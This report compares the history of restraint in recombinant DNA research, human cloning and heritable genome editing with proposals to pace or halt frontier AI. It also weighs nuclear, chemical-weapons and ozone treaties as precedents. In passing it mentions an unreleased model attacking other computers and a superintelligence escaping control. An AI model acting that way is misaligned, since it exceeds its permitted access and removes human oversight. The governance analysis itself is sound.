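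These are three separate limits, and only the two on cloning and the germline concern human beings.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Reproductive cloning | Heritable genome editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who agreed | Eleven American biologists, then laboratories in many countries | Many governments, from 1997 | Some governments from 1997, scientific academies from 2015 |
| What they ruled out | Two kinds of experiment with bacteria | Starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
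| Legal force | None during the pause; conditions on research grants from 1976 | National laws and a European treaty | National laws, a European treaty and American funding limits |
| What they left open | Most other genetic research | Cloning animals and, in some countries, cloning embryos for research | Editing patients' own cells and, in some countries, editing embryos for research |
| Known violations | None during the pause | None confirmed | One project, which produced three children |

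### The 1974 pause and the rules that replaced it

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another researcher, Robert Pollack, called Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published an easy way of joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria, which would soon allow many laboratories to do experiments like Berg's.

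In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight other biologists published a letter in *Science*. They asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that those bacteria do not naturally carry; and
- joining DNA from tumour-causing viruses, or other animal viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

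They urged caution about putting other animal DNA into bacteria but did not ask anyone to stop. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

The letter had no legal force, yet no scientist is known to have broken the pause in the seven months before the meeting. That record covers only open science. Also in 1974, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that later engineered antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax.

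About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. Some wanted no rules. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, now argued for lifting it, and Joshua Lederberg feared that temporary guidelines would become law. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable if their work made someone ill. On the last morning, all but a handful voted to replace the pause with graded containment, which matches the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment.

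The participants recommended two kinds of precaution, physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. For certain strains, NIH later required that no more than one in 100 million bacteria survive outside it. At that rate, if an accident released a million bacteria, the chance that any survived would be about 1%. The participants still advised against a few experiments, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

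The Asilomar meeting ended the pause, though people often remember it as the pause itself. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They were binding only on laboratories with NIH funding, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies promised to comply. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco broke the rules by using a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. They were racing a Harvard group to copy the rat gene for insulin. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

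The feared accidents did not happen, and experts concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become a germ that causes epidemics. NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the start of 1979 and loosened them further over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

The pause worked, but scientists gave up only two kinds of experiment for seven months, and within eight years they had regained most of their freedom. They agreed only on laboratory safety, and the organisers deliberately kept human genetic engineering off the agenda.

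### Bans on cloning people

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked private laboratories to refrain voluntarily. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened for signature a treaty against human cloning, which binds the countries that have ratified it. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and China prohibited it in regulations in 2003.

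The United Nations tried and failed to write a worldwide treaty against human cloning. Almost every government wanted to ban cloning to produce babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted against it because its wording could also cover research. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning, because the House of Representatives twice passed a ban on both reproductive and research cloning and the Senate never did.

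Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in the 29 years since scientists announced Dolly, the cloned sheep. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned a human, but never offered evidence.

The bans are probably only part of the reason no one is known to have cloned a human. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys, in work published in 2018, transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogates to get two healthy babies. A doctor who tried this with people would need many women willing to go through failed pregnancies, and very few parents want a clone.

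### Limits on heritable editing before the first births

More people want what heritable genome editing might offer. It could spare a child a severe inherited disease, and some people hope it could make children taller or cleverer.

Limits on human genetic engineering came early because they required nobody to give up anything useful. In 1985 the committee that NIH had created after Berg's letter announced that it would not consider proposals to alter the human germline, which nobody then knew how to do well. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty, allows doctors to change a person's genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. About 30 European countries have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, but they have criminal laws of their own. The United States, China and Russia are not parties.

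The invention of CRISPR in 2012 made the restraint more costly. CRISPR is a molecular tool that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it, after which the cell repairs the cut and may change the sequence as it does so. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, the American and Chinese academies of sciences and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers stated that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until two conditions held:

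- scientists had resolved the relevant questions of safety and effectiveness; and
- there was broad societal consensus that the proposed use was appropriate.

They supported continued laboratory research on embryos. Their statement had no legal force, and it ruled out clinical use only until certain conditions were met. In 2017 a committee of the American academies went further and set out criteria under which trials might be acceptable.

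Since 1996, Congress had prohibited federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but privately funded research remained legal. In December 2015, the same month as the summit, Congress attached a short clause, or rider, to the annual spending law. The rider forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use any money to receive an application for a trial in which researchers give an embryo a heritable genetic modification. Such a trial cannot legally start without FDA clearance, so the rider blocks all of them, although it does not make embryo editing a crime.

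The rider lapses unless Congress renews it each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it about two weeks later with support from both parties, according to *What Rider?*, an article by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that supports the ban. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) quotes Ben Hurlbut, an expert in science and technology studies, who credits the rider with having "held a line" and bought time for discussion.

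Doctors can avoid national rules by working abroad, as the American John Zhang had already done. He replaced the faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy, which have a little DNA of their own) in a woman's egg, and had the embryo transferred to her in Mexico, beyond the FDA's reach. She had a son in April 2016. The procedure made a heritable change that American regulators had not allowed, though it was not genome editing. Britain, by contrast, legalised a similar treatment by a vote of Parliament in 2015 and licensed a clinic to provide it. In July 2025 doctors there reported the first eight births.

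### He Jiankui's experiment

In 2017 He Jiankui, an associate professor at a university in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV, and offered to edit their embryos so that the children would resist infection. The edit targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The children did not need it, because clinics can already wash an infected man's sperm to avoid passing on the virus.

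He Jiankui's project relied on deception. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that prosecutors showed the team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples. The South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports that the court also found He Jiankui had given doctors false information, so they unknowingly implanted edited embryos in two women.

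A few outsiders knew about the project, but none of them spoke out publicly. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of a pregnancy in April 2018 and objected by email. Several researchers at American universities had also heard about the plans. A journalist revealed the project that November after finding it in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui then announced the birth of twin girls on YouTube, just before the second international summit opened in Hong Kong. The third child was born later, from the other pregnancy.

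He Jiankui seems to have expected praise, and at first he received some. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article on its website calling the births a historic breakthrough, then removed it. More than 120 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the experiment crazy. Scientists elsewhere condemned it almost unanimously, though George Church of Harvard asked for a more balanced discussion. The work was also poor. By He Jiankui's own data, neither twin had the natural variant that protects some people from HIV, and one still had a working copy of the gene.

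In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for illegal medical practice. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) adds that the trial was secret and that he was banned from reproductive medicine for life. He left prison in April 2022. In a January 2026 interview with the *New York Times*, he claimed that the three children were healthy (Zimmer, 2026), but no independent doctor has confirmed this.

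The norm against heritable gene editing did not prevent the first serious attempt to break it. China's rules already forbade what He Jiankui did, but hospitals enforced them through paperwork that a determined researcher could forge. China punished him only after the children were born, and the edits will remain in their cells and may pass to their descendants.

Still, the Chinese government imprisoned the scientist, even though his work had put China ahead of the rest of the world. Nobody in any other country has gone to prison for this kind of experiment.

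### The dispute over a moratorium

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment, but said in the same statement that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Critics thought this was the wrong lesson. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They included Paul Berg, several Chinese researchers, and the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang.

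They proposed that no country should allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided that it

- gave public notice and consulted other countries for perhaps two years;
- assessed the technical, medical and ethical case openly; and
- established that its own society broadly agreed.

The moratorium would not have covered laboratory research or the treatment of patients' own cells. It would have relied on governments' voluntary pledges instead of a treaty.

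Some leading scientists refused to support the moratorium proposed in *Nature*, although they agreed that nobody should edit a baby yet. Jennifer Doudna, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize for CRISPR with Charpentier, preferred strict regulation to an indefinite moratorium with no path to responsible use. The *Nature* proposal had a fixed length and included such a path, so her objection fits other moratoriums better. David Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit, thought a moratorium too rigid for a science that was changing quickly. His worry is more reasonable, because temporary bans can be hard to lift. The American rider has lasted more than ten years without a serious review of the evidence.

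Governments never formally adopted the moratorium. In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, said he too planned to implant embryos with an edited CCR5 gene. He later turned to deaf couples whose children would all inherit their deafness. The medical case for editing is stronger there because a clinic has no unaffected embryos to choose from. Rebrikov promised to wait for official permission. In October the Russian health ministry called clinical use premature, in line with advice from the World Health Organization, and there is no sign that he went ahead. Russia had no specific law against it, so the norm seems to have held because the regulator was reluctant to make Russia the exception.

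China tightened its rules after He Jiankui's prosecution. Prosecutors had charged him with practising medicine without a licence because no Chinese law specifically made embryo editing a crime. Since March 2021 it has been a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in especially serious cases. In July 2024 the science ministry issued an ethical guideline under which any clinical research on germline editing is "irresponsible and not permitted" (Wei, 2024, *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'*).

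The same guideline would allow China to consider clinical research once researchers understand the risks, have dealt with safety and effectiveness, and have broad social consensus. These conditions are nearly the same as those of the 2015 summit, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences had helped organise. China adopted an international standard that nobody could have forced on it, including the standard's provision for later clinical use.

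### Embryo editing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Foong's *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* summarises their reasons: the medical need is doubtful because couples can already use embryo screening or donated eggs and sperm, the techniques make unintended changes, and mistakes could pass to later generations. The three bodies also feared that reckless embryo editing would damage the reputation of treatments for existing patients. Their members develop those treatments, so they would give up little under a moratorium and it would protect their business. That makes their restraint less impressive, though it does not weaken their safety argument.

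*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) renewed the call in August 2026, when the technique had just noticeably improved. In June, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University had posted results from base editing, a newer method that nicks one strand of DNA and changes a single letter instead of cutting both strands. In Egli's earlier work with CRISPR, about half of the attempted repairs had failed, and some embryos had lost a whole chromosome.

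The June results looked much cleaner, with no large deletions and few small changes in the preprint described by Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. But the final version, published in *Nature* on 9 September, did report large deletions, although they occurred much less often than with CRISPR. In some experiments the intended edit reached every cell of the embryo, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), which also described the deletions. The editor also made unpredictable changes elsewhere in the DNA. Egli concluded that nobody can yet use the method safely to have children.

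The hardest problem is mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells end up with different DNA. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If 10 cells in a 100-cell embryo carry a harmful change and the clinic tests five at random, it will miss the change 58% of the time. A better editing tool would produce fewer embryos with harmful changes, but the clinic still could not be sure that any particular embryo was safe.

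Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, thought Egli's team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" that had limited embryo editing in American laboratories. That would be a different agreement from the one He Jiankui broke. The 2015 summit explicitly supported laboratory research, American scientists had edited embryos before, and Egli's embryos were never meant for pregnancy. Researchers in China have used base editing on embryos since 2017. In Britain, a team led by the University of Cambridge used it in 2026 to study a gene that early embryos need to develop.

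American funding limits, meant to keep the government out of embryo research, have left more of it to businesses that might profit from the results. Because Egli cannot use federal money, Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos and also makes predictions about height and intelligence, will support the next stage of the research.

Several companies have gone further and want to edit embryos and use them to start pregnancies. Preventive raised $30 million, the largest known investment in the field, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics had similar aims, but both have closed, one for lack of money and the other after a dispute between its founders. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics and was once married to He Jiankui, then started Origin Genomics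 in New York. In September 2026 the company was still testing its technique on cells, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026).

These companies and the scientific societies give different estimates of how long the work will take. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry, a co-founder of another company, suggested that someone with enough money could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three societies think it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks. Both could be right, since someone could implant edited embryos before the risks are understood well enough to justify it.

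The most defensible use of germline editing is for couples who would be all but certain to pass a single-gene disorder to every embryo, but this market is tiny. Undark cites an analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which found that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Other couples can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. A company that wants many customers therefore has a reason to offer enhancement, and Berry told the Berkeley audience that enhancement was the only real purpose of germline editing. But most traits that parents might pay for depend on hundreds or thousands of genes, and Egli doubts that anyone could safely change more than about five in one embryo.

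The companies could try to persuade Congress to drop the American rider, as Manhattan Genomics wanted, but this has not worked so far. In June 2026 the House passed a 2027 spending bill that keeps the restriction, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026). As another way round the rider, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. These laws generally require a treatment to have passed an early safety trial, but the rider stops such a trial from starting in the United States.

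Going abroad is the most realistic of the three. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) cites bans in over 70 countries, but many others have no clear rule. Preventive has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates, which a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues listed among five countries whose bans had exceptions. After reports about these plans, Senator Cornyn asked the US health department to confirm that Preventive was following federal rules (*Sen. Cornyn Letter to HHS on Embryonic Gene Editing*, 2025).

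Patent holders also restrict germline editing. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses several of the main editing tools, prohibits licensees from using them to modify the human germline. A company working abroad might ignore the prohibition, but it would have trouble selling its services in countries that enforce the patents.

### How long the limit on heritable editing has lasted

The norm held for 21 years between the Oviedo Convention in 1997 and He Jiankui's announcement, but for most of that time nobody had a practical way to break it. CRISPR had made the experiment feasible by the 2015 summit, and He's announcement came slightly less than three years later. No further project has become public in the eight years since.

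The record is too short to establish that fear of prison stopped everyone else. If a single violation were equally likely to happen at any time in the 11 years since the summit, it would have a 27% chance of falling in the first three. Egli's discovery in 2020 that CRISPR could destroy whole chromosomes was another good reason not to try.

There may also have been unreported cases. An edited baby looks like any other, and He Jiankui's secret came out partly because he wanted fame. A private clinic working for a few rich clients would have more reason to stay quiet. A large hidden industry is unlikely, because technicians and patients could talk and a company hoping to build a business would eventually have to advertise, but one or two births could plausibly have been kept secret.

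The limit on using the technology held, but the technology kept improving, from crude cuts in unviable embryos in 2015 to edits that reached every cell of some embryos in 2026. This restraint is therefore closer to withholding a finished AI model than to pausing its development. Only the 1974 pause, which was much shorter, stopped scientists from doing the research.

The 2015 organisers set two conditions, one about safety and the other requiring broad societal consensus. Better editors could eventually satisfy the first, which would make the second matter more, but nobody has said how to measure consensus. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country favoured changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. In 16 of them, majorities also thought that scientific research on gene editing was a misuse of technology.

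## Whether the conditions for restraint are present in AI

Campaigners for an AI slowdown cite the limits on human genetic engineering because China and the United States both observe them. In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Tristan Harris (2025) said people might once have thought a race for designer babies and super soldiers was inevitable, but "even the US and China coordinated to prevent that kind of research, too". In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) lists human cloning and germline engineering among technologies that humanity chose not to develop, and he wants humanity to make the same choice about AI that generally outperforms people. Grace adds that many countries have barely pursued genetic manipulation of humans, even though it could make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to hold back.

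### The argument from precedent

Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Heritable genome editing could have given a country or company something valuable.
2. Rival countries, including China, gave it up because of the harm it might do.
3. Frontier AI resembles heritable editing in whatever respects made this possible.

Therefore rivals could also give up frontier AI capability to avoid harm.

Harris overstates premise 2. The US and China never made an agreement about embryos. Each had its own rules, and the closest they came to coordinating was the 2015 summit that their scientific academies helped organise. Neither country stopped the research. Harris also says they acted once the risk of off-target edits became clear, but some of the limits are decades older than CRISPR. Grace's version is more accurate, and in one way more encouraging, because if very different countries tend to arrive at similar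 caution independently, some restraint is possible without a treaty.

The argument needs premise 3 if it is meant to show that the United States and China would probably slow AI down. In that case the example has to be similar to AI, and Harris admits that AI is much harder. A single example is enough to refute the claim that rivals never give up a valuable technology, even if it has little in common with AI.

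### Seven conditions that may explain the genetic limits

| Condition | Heritable genome editing | Frontier AI | Does AI meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little near-term profit | Very few couples need it | Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres | No |
| Little military value | An edited soldier would take 18 years to grow up | Models can already find and exploit software flaws | No |
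| Available substitutes | Embryo screening, donated eggs and sperm | Existing models and specialised AI | For some purposes |
| Visible results | Parents or staff may talk, but an edited child looks like any other | Large data centres are easy to see; what runs inside them is not | Partly |
| A small profession that can punish defectors | Doctors need licences, and scientists need grants and journals | There are few frontier developers, but nobody can strike them off | Partly |
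| Public revulsion | Strong against designer babies, weak against preventing disease | Many people fear superintelligence and use chatbots every day | Partly |
| A limit on one use | Bans on pregnancy, while laboratory research continues | Pacing would restrict the capability itself | No |

Counting how many of the conditions are present in AI would be a mistake, because nobody knows how much each one contributed to restraint. Profit may well have mattered more than all the others combined.

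Investors are already testing the limits on human genetic modification. The campaign group GMWatch warns that several billionaires are now backing companies that want to create genetically modified children. But the largest known investment in the field is $30 million, and Microsoft alone put more than 400 times as much into OpenAI. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas observes that countries have found it easier to abandon technologies with long development paths, uncertain payoffs and no profitable uses before the end. AI developers, by contrast, can sell every improvement as they make it.

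### Would rulers stop AI to protect themselves?

Even people who want a halt accept that AI has military value. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* acknowledges that the major military powers have a clear incentive to use superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage.

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks self-interest will make governments hold back anyway. In a debate with Dean Ball, who helped draft the American government's AI Action Plan, Tegmark distinguished the race for economic and military dominance, in which countries build AI tools they control, from the race to release a superintelligence that nobody controls. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he is confident that China's Communist Party would never let a company build something that might overthrow the Party.

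If Tegmark is right, AI meets an important condition for restraint that heritable editing did not, because a government that allowed an uncontrollable AI would endanger itself, rather than just some children, as with embryo editing.

Tegmark's evidence about China is thin, however. It includes a story from Elon Musk, who reportedly warned senior Chinese officials in the spring of 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China instead of the Party. Tegmark says that China introduced its first AI regulations within about a month. But its rules on recommendation algorithms had already been in force since March 2022.

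The argument also requires rulers to believe that the system would be uncontrollable. Ball replied that it is a big leap to assume developers will build the dangerous kind of superintelligence. He puts the chance of doom at about 0.1%, while Tegmark puts it above 90% if governments don't regulate. A government that shared Ball's view would see little danger to itself and much to gain.

### Substitutes, secrecy and professional discipline

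A couple who give up gene editing can usually still have a healthy child by screening embryos. Aguirre thinks AI is similar, and that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it really wants from systems below a fixed limit on computing power. This is plausible for a hospital that wants help with its paperwork. But a developer or an army often wants a better model than its rival has, and an older model can't meet that need.

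AI development may be more visible than genetic work. An embryologist can edit an embryo in a small private clinic, while a frontier model needs a very large number of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on this. It says monitoring chips is feasible largely because making them is so complex and centralised, and that preventing dangerous training would be much harder if a few chips were enough. However, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, points out that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine.

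The draft treaty cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept bans on research. It also predicts that making dangerous AI research socially unacceptable would have a large effect, because most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed. But frontier AI research is among the best-paid and most admired work in computer science. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work as well in a field where so many people have invested their careers.

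Even biologists struggled to discipline one another. In the Berggruen Institute's *The Humility of Bioscientists*, Jennifer Doudna recalls that scientists from several countries agreed that they had to work together on the responsible use of CRISPR, but says "there's no obvious way to do that". Hospitals, funders and regulators did much of the enforcing.

Those institutions have an advantage over AI companies because they do not profit from what they approve. As AI Impacts explains, people blame a regulator when something it approved goes wrong, but give it little credit when an approval turns out well. This makes regulators cautious, sometimes far too cautious. An AI company that decides whether its own model is safe enough has the opposite incentive, since it earns the revenue from a launch and other people bear much of the risk.

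### A limit on use and a limit on capability

Biologists agreed not to start pregnancies with edited embryos but continued to improve the editing. Most of them lost nothing by agreeing, because they could still publish, win grants and found companies that treat patients' own cells. AI pacing would restrict the research itself, which is what frontier researchers are paid to do.

Biologists could separate research from use because an edited embryo in a dish cannot hurt anyone until someone transfers it to a womb, and doctors and regulators can forbid that step. AI has no equally clear step, because an unreleased model can still attack other computers, as happened at Hugging Face, or speed up its developer's research.

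The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA is a closer precedent because it stopped actual experiments, but it covered only two kinds of experiment and lasted seven months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* instead cites Asilomar to argue that risky research can go ahead under careful controls without sacrificing progress, and notes that decades of work under tiered containment produced no documented public health incident. That is a good precedent for safety rules, but not for slowing down. The rules may also deserve less credit for the clean record than the bacteria's low risk, since the early fears turned out to be exaggerated.

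A limit on one especially dangerous activity would be more like the limits on gene editing. For instance, governments could forbid AI systems to design their successors without human approval and leave the rest of AI research alone. China might find this easier to accept. Faisal reports that Gao Wen, the government adviser who rejected a slowdown, wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy instead of holding the technology back. But as with CRISPR, the underlying technology would keep improving, so breaking the rule would become easier and more tempting every year.

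AI may also need a much more reliable limit than the genetic norm, which has had one known violation in the 11 years since the 2015 summit. One event is far too few to estimate the rate well, but at that rate, the chance of at least one violation would be 17% in two years and 60% in ten. He Jiankui's violation affected three children. AI Impacts warns that if a single AI system could endanger everyone, even norms and regulations as successful as those for nuclear power would be inadequate. A brief violation of a pacing agreement would usually do much less harm, but a secret project could last longer.

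### Weapons, ozone and the terms of an agreement

Campaigners also cite other precedents. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a possible treaty, Aaron Scher points to the American–Soviet nuclear agreements, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. These cases involve real military or commercial sacrifices, so they are more informative about AI than embryo editing is.

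The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, but this did not persuade the Soviet government to do the same.

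Nuclear weapons were even more valuable to the United States and the Soviet Union, yet the two countries agreed to limit them because each could check on the other. In 1972 they froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let inspectors watch. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

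But the superpowers limited only what they could check. The 1972 freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added more. The 1963 test ban, which Harris cites, did not cover underground explosions, which were harder to detect. Both countries carried out more tests after the ban than before it. Similarly, a limit on the number of chips used to train a model would not stop developers from finding better algorithms.

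The terms of an agreement also mattered. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, rejected the plan and tested one in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. The superpowers did not limit their missiles until the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. This suggests that an agreement keeping China permanently in second place would be hard to reach.

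An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. One reason, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026), is that companies as well as states have to agree. But a government can bind its companies by law, so the need for their agreement is a smaller obstacle than their influence over whether such a law passes.

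The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more hopeful case. It required countries to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. China joined in 1991. When emissions of one banned gas rose after 2012, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell.

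The United States and its allies could create a similar trade penalty by selling AI chips only to countries that accepted a limit. At present Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips regardless of what China does about safety, so China cannot expect better access in return for slowing down.

### Restraint without a treaty

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have captured substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what they cost:

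| Technology | Value given up | What stopped or slowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoengineering (putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition and accidents |
| Challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Cautious ethics boards |

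These sums are large enough to be tempting, but it isn't clear that anyone could have collected them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that geoengineering would bring a large country a net gain of about $10 billion a year, which is between 0.1% and 1% of the benefit to the world. Almost all of the benefit would go to other countries, so it is less surprising that no country has paid for it. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture.

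Geoengineering also shows that a taboo can weaken quickly. Scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50. Opponents still blocked two planned outdoor experiments after 2010, but their success may not last. In 2025 a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments, and the private company Stardust raised $60 million to develop the technology.

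Nuclear power shows how much ordinary regulation can slow a technology. In *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger writes that in 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. They supplied about 20%. No US reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. Heninger thinks American regulation slowed nuclear research worldwide, since countries still build reactors to designs from before 1970. Innovation usually depends on a few places, and it does not simply move abroad when a government stifles it.

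This is the best evidence in these studies for slowing down unilaterally, but it applies poorly to AI. China already has several companies within months of the frontier, so the work could continue there despite American regulation. Countries also made different choices about nuclear power. Italy closed its plants, France kept most of its plants running, and China has built dozens of reactors since the American slowdown began.

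Many people now regret some of this restraint. AI Impacts calls public support for the present nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken". Grace notes that from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Most of those deaths can't be blamed on the ban, since there is still no licensed vaccine. These cases show that institutions can resist a valuable technology for decades, including when they shouldn't, which is both encouraging and worrying for anyone who wants an AI slowdown.

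### Forgotten failures and technologies nobody wanted

Lists of precedents can mislead because people choose what goes on them. Suppose a campaigner can name ten dangerous technologies that rivals gave up. Ten successes in 12 attempts would mean that rivals usually succeed, but ten in 100 would mean that they usually fail. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and choosing promising examples, which is a sensible way to learn how restraint works but cannot show how often it works. AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case but has not investigated it.

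A reader of Heninger's essay complained that it left out bans that failed. One was the Hague declaration of 1899, in which the main European powers, including Germany and France, renounced shells designed to spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which the declaration did not cover, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

Maas thinks people remember the weapons that countries built better than the ones they abandoned. Maas's examples of abandoned weapons include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas also counts 31 to 38 countries that pursued or considered nuclear weapons. Only nine have them today, so roughly three-quarters stopped.

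That figure is impressive, but the United States, Russia and China are all among the nine. Several countries outside the nine stopped under American pressure or relied on American protection, so their restraint is better evidence that a great power can stop smaller countries than that it will stop itself.

Other examples may not be restraint. Maas acknowledges that countries dropped some projects because they seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant. An army with thousands of bombs that can each destroy a city does not need one that can destroy a continent. Maas also attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the electric cars' heavy batteries and short range are probably enough to explain it.

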